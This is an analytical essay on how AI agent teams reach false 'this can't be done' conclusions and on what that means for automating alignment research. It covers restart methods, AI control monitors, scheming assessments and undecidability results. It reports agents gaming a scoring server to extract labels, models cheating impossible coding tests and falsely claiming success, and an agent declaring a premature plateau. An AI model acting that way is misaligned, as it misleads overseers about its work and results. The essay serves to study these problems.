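Suppose one agent needs an hour for the first stage and nine for the second, while another needs nine for the first and one for the second. Each takes ten hours alone, but together they need only two if each does the stage it is faster at. This assumes that agents can pass on their progress without losing time and keep searching in different ways. If they all copy the same idea, the group performs like a smaller one.

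Sharing can also rescue an idea that seems to have failed, as it did in a packing problem. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and one team's early methods stalled at a score of about 0.80. An agent then suggested placing each piece where it touched as many filled squares as possible. Its program was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent read the message and wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code. This raised the score to nearly 0.87 and, after further work, past 0.90. A third agent improved the rule again, and the team finished at 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894 and the 0.883 reached by the best of 60 single agents. If the first agent had reported only that its idea didn't help, the second might never have tried it.

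The teams' instructions described a suspected ceiling as "a claim to disconfirm, not a reason to quit". Each agent had to choose an approach that no other agent had claimed and spend part of its time trying to disprove the leading idea or its own. Negative results went into a shared file of "disconfirmations". After three attempts without improvement, an agent had to change to a structurally different method.

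Park and colleagues gave every team the same instructions, so the results can't show what the file of disconfirmations contributed. Some of the teams' advantage may come from the order to keep going rather than from communication. Teams of five only ever finished four of the 25 games, so the gains were also concentrated. When each agent had only a fifth of the usual number of moves, teams did worse than a single agent with the same total number of moves.

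In Zollman's model, well-connected groups were more likely to abandon a good option together. Park and colleagues' agents had two protections against this: they could check the score of anything a teammate shared, and they had instructions not to converge early. A second task suggests that the remaining variety was useful. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Late in the run, one agent's version was 1,993 bytes, larger than the team's best of 1,970. The agent kept it and combined it with part of a teammate's design to reach 1,959 bytes, and another agent trimmed two more. None of the agents working alone beat the human record of 2,461 bytes.

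### Starting again from the best result

Sharing doesn't prevent an agent from becoming attached to its own history. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up a program for a simulated processor. After 34 turns, one agent had a program that took 1,710 clock cycles. It wrote "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration" and proposed nothing. The same agent later reached 1,644 cycles, and a team reached 1,077. This false limit is clearer than those in the quantum-computing and dimension-25 cases because the agent stated it in words and later beat it.

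Across three single-agent runs on this task, 532 of 763 completed turns produced no new program, and these turns used two thirds of the money. In all but one of those 532 turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared a plateau.

One agent rejected a promising idea because it had compared the idea's cost with the wrong number. In a later turn, the agent corrected the comparison and worked out how to implement the idea, but still declined to try it because it seemed too complex and risky.

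Tan and colleagues' remedy is to regularly discard the agents' conversations and every program except the best so far. New agents then start from that program with no knowledge of the failed attempts. At equal cost, teams restarted this way scored 1.9% to 15% better than four separate agents, depending on the task, and about 10% better on average over four tasks. But those teams also shared their programs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of sharing.

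A smaller experiment does separate them. Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled on a programming-contest problem and gave each agent 30 more attempts, either letting it continue as it was or making it forget first.

| Stalled run | Gain if the agents continued | Gain if they forgot |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four that shared programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

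Forgetting also cost just over half as much, because the agents no longer reread a long history. The figures are averages of only three runs, and the team's gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points.

Agents made bolder changes after forgetting their earlier work. Over the first ten attempts, a typical edit changed 40 lines, compared with six for agents that had not forgotten. On the processor task, one team had brought its program down to 1,201 cycles by saving a few cycles at a time. After a reset, a new agent tried a different way of reading the data. Its first version was much slower, at 1,409 cycles, and its second was no better than the starting point. It then borrowed a small trick from a teammate and reached 1,136. An agent that remembered a long series of small gains might well have stopped after the first version.

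These results seem to conflict with the puzzle experiments in *LongPuzzleBench*, where agents with erased memories returned to the same dead ends. The likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues' agents inherited the best program, so they lost the history of the search but not its progress, while the puzzle agents had to start the level again.

Forgetting also wastes effort when a limit is real, since new agents will try the same hopeless ideas as the old ones. Tan and colleagues tested one fairly weak model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on tasks where most resets led to an improvement. A group could reduce the wasted effort by keeping its records but hiding them from some of its members. Those agents would then independently test whatever the others believed impossible.

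### Trying to refute a finding first

Discarding a record removes good findings along with bad ones. The alternative is to check each finding before it enters the record. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Build, Don't Play*, describe AutoTavern, a system in which AI agents spent 20 days developing a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online game for eight people. The agents communicated only through a shared record, and their work had to pass five checks:

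- Any change to the code had to pass a full set of tests.
- A trained player could run only with the version of the simulator it had trained on.
- Comparisons between players had to use the same simulator version and several random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events.
- A new player had to prove itself on seeds that had played no part in its selection.
- It then played real games against people, which the agents compared with the simulator.

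If a later result contradicted an earlier finding, the agents added a correction that pointed back to it and left the original in place.

In one experiment, a player's rate of first places appeared to rise by 23.6 percentage points. The player had been trying out moves on copies of the game, but each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the player could see what would happen next in the real game. When the agents gave each copy new random numbers, the gain disappeared, with a new estimate of −0.65 points, give or take 1.14. In another case, the agents picked the best of many saved versions of a player. It looked one to two points better than before, but on new seeds it was 0.7 points worse.

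Ma and Wang never ran the system without these checks, so nobody knows how much the checks improved the final player. None of the six errors they describe is a false limit, and most made the system or its tests look better than they were. Catching such errors may still prevent false limits indirectly. If the 23.6-point gain had entered the record, every legitimate method would have looked like a failure by comparison, and agents might have concluded that no legitimate player could do so well.

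A check aimed at false limits would have to examine failures just as closely. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that comes closer to this. Reviewers look for counterexamples, circular reasoning and hidden assumptions in each proposed strategy or proof, and their objections stay attached to it. A failed attempt has to be recorded with a specific mathematical objection, because later agents can't learn from a general verdict of failure what is still worth using. The paper also mentions another system, Momus, which extracts the key conjectures from stalled proofs and has fresh copies of the model try to prove each one and its negation. Applied to an impossibility claim, this would make it some agent's explicit job to show that the thing can be done.

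Agents may also challenge each other without a formal procedure. In one group at Google DeepMind, agents reported invalid proofs that their peers had submitted.

### When no score is available

In most of the experiments described here, agents could quickly learn from a program whether a new result was better than the old one. Park and colleagues also tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of practical computing jobs where this was harder because the official check runs only after the agents have finished. Teams of two completed 60.7% of the jobs, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.4%. The difference is small and comes from only a few trials, but the large advantage that teams had in the games had disappeared.

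The agents on these jobs had some feedback, but it could mislead them. One job was to compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and the agents' test confirmed that their answer was an eigenvalue but not that it was the largest. Another job involved setting up a mailing list, and the test covered subscribing but not unsubscribing or sending announcements. An agent that shares a result after passing such a test may be spreading a mistake.

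The model of stages leads to the same conclusion. If nobody can recognise progress before the end, the task effectively has a single stage, and the two formulas become identical. Communication then doesn't make the group faster, and it can reduce variety if the agents start to copy each other. Separate attempts are safer, as long as someone can judge them at the end.

Forgetting also depends on a score, because someone has to decide which result is best to keep. If the score is wrong, the agents throw away evidence that might have exposed the error and start again from the wrong result. When an agent claims that no TabPFN detector can exist, a program has nothing to score. A rival agent could refute the claim by building a detector, but somebody would first have to decide which data the detector should work on and how often it may be wrong.

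## What this means for alignment research done by AI agents

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and AI agents already do some of it. Some alignment problems have a score that agents can try to improve. But there is no such score for whether a new model is safe to release, and people may discover a mistake only after the model has done harm.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

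*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear numerical measure has improved, such as how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In "normal science", they also have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments or check it mathematically. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category, including the discovery that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways. In "conceptual research", neither method helps much, and people can only think and argue. This category includes threat models, overall strategies and parts of any safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

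The categories depend on the evidence available at the time. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Questions can therefore change category. For example, researchers now run experiments on forms of AI deception that they could once discuss only in theory.

False impossibility claims are hardest to overturn in conceptual research because people may disagree about whether a proposed counterexample works. Suppose an agent concludes that no test can reveal whether a model is hiding its goals, and somebody proposes a test. The proposal refutes the claim only if the test detects hidden goals, and the two sides may disagree about whether it does. Karatsuba didn't have this problem because anyone could multiply two numbers using his method and check the answer.

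### Nine agents on a problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate computing environments, posted their findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. They had to train a strong model (four billion parameters) using only the answers of a weaker one (half a billion). This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

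The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, where the task is to pick the better of two replies. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some abused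 this to find correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. But the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data not used in the search, so stolen labels can't explain the whole gain. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the other successful methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They could easily have claimed that the method doesn't work on large models. Instead, they suspected their own set-up. They had made the model choose between two replies in a single token, and had not tried letting it reason first.

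Their report describes no case of an agent wrongly ruling out a direction. If anything, the human researchers were too pessimistic, since the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. But the researchers measured how varied the agents' ideas were, not why agents dropped them, so they could have missed a few directions that agents wrongly ruled out.

The experiment's results could lead to false impossibility claims. Methods based on reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. Readers of a forum post that left out the model's size could wrongly conclude that these methods can't work at all. Also, when the researchers didn't assign each agent its own broad direction, most of the agents soon settled on a few ideas, and the team's score rose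 more slowly and ended lower than when they did.

Some failures also have to be diagnosed before anyone can interpret them. For example, a training run fails if the updates to the model's weights become enormous, but changing the settings may fix it. Wen and colleagues found in early development that an agent could read the training logs and get such an idea to work, whereas an automatic search that used only the score might drop the whole direction.

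### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained small open models for about half an hour at a time and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

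Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated c, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed. The overall score for k benchmarks was the geometric mean,

(c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k).

With two benchmarks, an agent that closes 40% of one gap and 10% of the other scores 20%, while an agent that closes 40% of one and none of the other scores zero. An agent therefore can't win by improving on only one benchmark. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

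For every failure, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. These methods also did better in almost all of the audits with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The variety of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When one team worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The negative figure means that training made the model worse.

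Agents did about equally well whether they started from a human's idea or chose their own direction. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Agents began with one of these ideas in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups of agents had read the same survey of human research, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair trial, so the result is only about who picks the starting point. The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea for all seven failures, but that comparison is much less fair because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

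Another experiment shows how a restricted search can produce a convincing plateau. The researchers reran the search on sycophancy but limited what the agents could change.

| What the agents could use | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Ordinary training on example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, plus training the model to match a copy of itself | 18.7% |
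| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The agents in the first row tried more methods than any other team and still did worst. Someone who saw only their results might have concluded that training can hardly reduce sycophancy in this model. Most of the limit came from the type of training allowed, so more attempts with new data would not have shown what the other types could do. Each row is a single run on one small model, so the order of the first two rows is unreliable, but the gap between them and the last row is large.

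Chen and colleagues reported another plateau after twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The agents' best acceptable score was 21.61, and the last 41 submissions did not improve on it. Another submission had scored 48.02 but was not acceptable because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. The researchers wrote that 21.61 was where the search had stopped, "not a demonstrated limit", and that a method without this drawback might exist.

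The teams' attempts were also far from independent. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. In a jailbreak test, the researchers gave some teams five different human ideas to start from and other teams one shared idea, then measured the variety of their methods by entropy. The teams with five ideas started with the equivalent of about 3.7 equally used types of method, and those with one idea started with about 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs both groups were down to about 1.3. The loss of variety didn't noticeably hurt their scores, but if such a team had found nothing, its hundreds of attempts would have been weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

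### Ten reassuring papers with one assumption

Both Anthropic experiments used problems that could be scored. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The paper is about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one.

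The most important such task is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Even then, the assessment can be badly wrong, either because individual findings contain unnoticed errors or because someone combines correct findings incorrectly.

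Ten papers could each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI agents work. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds that a system is scheming start out even, and each reassuring result is half as likely if it is. Ten independent results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case all ten results would be equally likely whether or not the system is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, more than 90 times as high. Further papers with the same assumption could never bring it below 9%.

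Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes only the errors people notice. Agents may make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. They also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

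Some of these errors already appear on tasks that are easy to check. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The paper does not measure how often AI-written alignment research misleads its reviewers, or how that rate compares with human work. Its argument is best supported on correlated errors, which other researchers have measured directly in language models.

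Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments contradict it. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, but eventually gave it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this process, because an overoptimistic assessment may lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Some ways of correcting a group's false impossibility claims still work on safety questions. A single prompt that makes a model deceive its user refutes the claim that no such prompt exists, however convincing the argument for that claim seemed. Reviewers can look for hidden assumptions, and separate teams can test a conclusion, as long as they don't all rely on the same assumption. Restarting from the best result is much less useful without a reliable score to identify it.

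### The case for optimism

Carlsmith takes the same difficulties seriously but thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Much of the work resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. Alignment research is easier in some ways, because researchers can rerun a model under slightly different conditions, inspect its internals, change them and see the effect, all at computer speed. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating AI work, and some of those improvements should carry over to alignment research.

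Carlsmith also argues that agents don't have to solve the hardest problems first. An enormous amount of experimental work could go into better ways of checking arguments. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether an AI system helps those people find them. They could also hide a recent scientific result from a model and see whether non-specialists can use the model to rediscover it. He is cautiously optimistic that building an automated researcher as good as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

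The Anthropic results support the experimental part of this case. In the August study, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, they raised its score in a Petri audit to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The agents had been working to improve the score on this kind of audit, so the result doesn't show that the two models would be similarly safe in use. But a few years ago, people could reasonably have doubted that agents could do this work.

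Carlsmith and the researchers at the Institute agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want experiments on questions with known answers, and both regard the final judgement about safety as partly conceptual. They differ mainly over how far success on checkable questions would justify trusting AI on the rest. One difficulty is that people can check whether an AI reviewer is right when it points out a missing assumption, but they have nothing to examine when it reports that nothing is missing. Such a report is itself an impossibility claim, because it asserts that nobody could find a flaw.

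### What the different mistakes cost

A false claim that a problem can't be fixed closes off a useful line of research. The loss can be serious if the fix was important, but the people involved still know they have a problem. A later team can reopen the question unless the original team deletes the data or stops all related work. The worst case is probably that a company releases a flawed model because it believes nobody could do better.

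A false claim that no attack exists is more dangerous because it sounds like good news, and acting on it means approving the system. It is also an impossibility claim, since it covers every possible attack. Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between failing to align a model while aware of the failure and failing while confident of success.

A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and none produces a harmful reply. The true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million similar conversations. That estimate also assumes that users' prompts resemble the random ones, but an attacker searches for prompts that cause harm and needs to find only one.

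Refusing to accept a true limit wastes effort and can lead an agent to try routes that nobody has authorised.

| Mistake | Immediate result | How people might discover it |
|---|---|---|
| A false "this can't be fixed" | A useful direction closes | Somebody tries again and succeeds |
| A false "no attack exists" | An unsafe system gets approval | A tester finds an attack, or an attacker does |
| Refusing a true limit | Work continues without any prospect of success | Somebody checks the proof and its conditions |

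Impossibility claims need stronger evidence when acting on a false one would do more harm. A weak argument may be enough to move an agent to a more promising project for a week, if the record makes clear that the old one is still open, but it should never be enough to declare a system safe. Developers' incentives work against this standard, because they can go ahead with what they want if they accept a false claim that no attack exists, but not if they accept a false claim that a problem can't be fixed.

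### Can anyone certify that an agent will keep its goal?

In November 2026, the trade news site PPC Land reported on an impossibility claim about alignment under a very broad headline, *No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues* (Rijo, 2026). The article gives some of the missing conditions further down. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the paper it covers, comes from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and proves two different results.

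One impossibility result concerns a monitor that reads only an agent's own log. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to update service A, which the agent reaches through a network nickname. If the nickname secretly points to service B, every command and reply in the log may still look the same. The monitor then has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The argument is sound, and it is the same kind as the TabPFN agent's correct point about an alarm that receives only the inputs. Adding more monitors that read the same log won't help, but trustworthy information about where the nickname points solves the problem. The result applies only where both cases can really occur, which someone has to establish for each system.

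The other result concerns whether an agent will keep its goal in the future. For any computer program P, we can build an agent that runs P in the background one step at a time. The agent follows its authorised goal while P is running and switches to another goal if P ever stops. A procedure that could tell whether each such agent keeps its goal for ever could therefore also tell whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no algorithm can judge all these agents correctly.

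Both proofs are correct, but they rely on conditions that don't fit in a headline. Li, Liu and colleagues state these conditions themselves, along with most of the ways around them.

| What the proofs require | What is possible if one drops the requirement |
|---|---|
| The procedure has to judge every program in a class that includes the agents described above | Certifying agents with a simpler, restricted design |
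| It has to cover an unlimited future | Checking a fixed number of steps by simulating them |
| It has to give an answer every time | Certifying the clear cases and declining the others |
| It has to be right every time | Giving a guarantee with a stated probability of error |
| The monitor may read only the agent's record | Comparing the record with outside information |

The first four rows belong to the result about the future, and the last to the result about records. A company that wants to deploy one agent for a month needs none of the first four. Taken literally, the headline is also too broad, because it would rule out certifying an agent that ignores all its inputs and repeats one harmless action forever.

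Other papers make similarly broad claims. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to conclude that "no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain". Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, which people do produce. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) has an even bolder title, but acknowledges that the hardness results don't cover every restricted system or every property.

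In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result for arbitrary systems and look for a class of systems to which it doesn't apply. They propose building AI from parts with proven properties and requiring that every computation finish. A network with inputs of L bits has only 2^L possible inputs, so in principle a program could test them all. But a 40-character message has 320 bits, and no computer could test 2^320 inputs.

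Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to have a second program, the judge, check each output before it leaves the system and replace anything it rejects with a safe default. This guarantees that the system never produces an output the judge would reject, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Their approach gets around the theorem but leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved.

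The two proofs in *The Ineliminable Anchor* don't establish its main conclusion, that human judgement can't be eliminated from AI systems that serve human purposes. The result about records shows that a monitor may need outside information, but a database or a sensor could supply it. The result about the future applies to every mechanical procedure, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it would take a separate argument to settle whether people could do any better. The need for human judgement comes mostly from the paper's initial definition of the goal as whatever an authorised person or institution has laid down. That is a reasonable view of who should be in charge, and they treat the question of who may change a goal as a normative one, but the view should not be presented as if it had been proved.

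The practical advice in the paper also depends on its assumptions. PPC Land mentions checks "every 13 steps". This figure comes from supposing that each step is correct with a probability of at least 95%, and asking how many steps can pass before the guaranteed chance that all of them are correct falls below one half:

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51, but 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

If the required chance is 90% instead of 50%, the answer drops from 13 steps to two. If the requirement stays at 50% but each step is 99% reliable, the answer rises to 68 steps.

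### Recording negative results and testing them again

Agents that do alignment research will produce far more negative results than anyone can check, and most of these will be useful. The aim should be to record them so that a later reader can tell a failed attempt from a limit on what is possible.

A group should report every negative result with its date, model, method, data, budget and test. For the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a useful note would record that one method gained half a point on one preference dataset, within the noise, when the model had to choose in a single token. "Weak-to-strong training doesn't help large models" would be a much worse note because it omits those limits. The date matters because a method that was too hard for a small model may work on its successor. Each note could also include a condition for reopening the question, such as the arrival of a more capable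 model or a new type of training. In the sycophancy experiment, permission to use one more type of training would have been a good reason to look again.

An agent that reports a negative result should include its reasons, logs and code, so that a later agent can tell whether the idea failed or the program had a bug. If the result is an argument, the note should list its assumptions and identify which of them would have to be false for the idea to work. If the argument is a proof, checking whether those assumptions hold for the actual system is a better use of time than trying to do what the theorem rules out. Summaries should also state the conditions under which the result holds, since most readers will read only the summary.

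Groups also need to pay for independent retests, because an agent with a score to improve has little reason to revisit a direction that everyone else has abandoned. Chen and colleagues estimated that model usage for one of their agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that rate, a retest by five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing hardware. Suppose a direction still has a 44% chance of being workable after one method has repeatedly failed, and a new approach would succeed 20% of the time if it is. The retest then has roughly a 9% chance of success, so a group that ran many such retests would pay about $11,000 for each direction it recovered, which is less than the whole April experiment cost.

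Paying for a new team achieves little if it repeats the old team's ideas. Different starting points may not prevent this, since the jailbreak teams lost their variety within about 20 methods. A group could also hide the earlier conclusions from the new team, or require unusual methods throughout the search. Chen and colleagues tried the second option on two failures by letting agents test only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so a group would want to run searches both with and without this requirement.

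Claims that no attack exists need the strictest treatment. The people or agents who test them should be separate from those who built the defence, use a different model where possible, and be rewarded for finding a real attack. Their report should list the kinds of attack they tried and how long they spent on each. If they find nothing, they should conclude only that this team found no attack with these methods by this date. A developer who wants to release the system anyway should monitor it and have a way to withdraw it in case someone else finds an attack.

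A group could test whether its habits work. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses agents to help find them. The hidden errors could include unsupported claims that a problem has no solution or that a defence has no weakness. The organisers would know which claims were false, so they could count how many the second team accepted and how many it caught only because someone reran the experiment.
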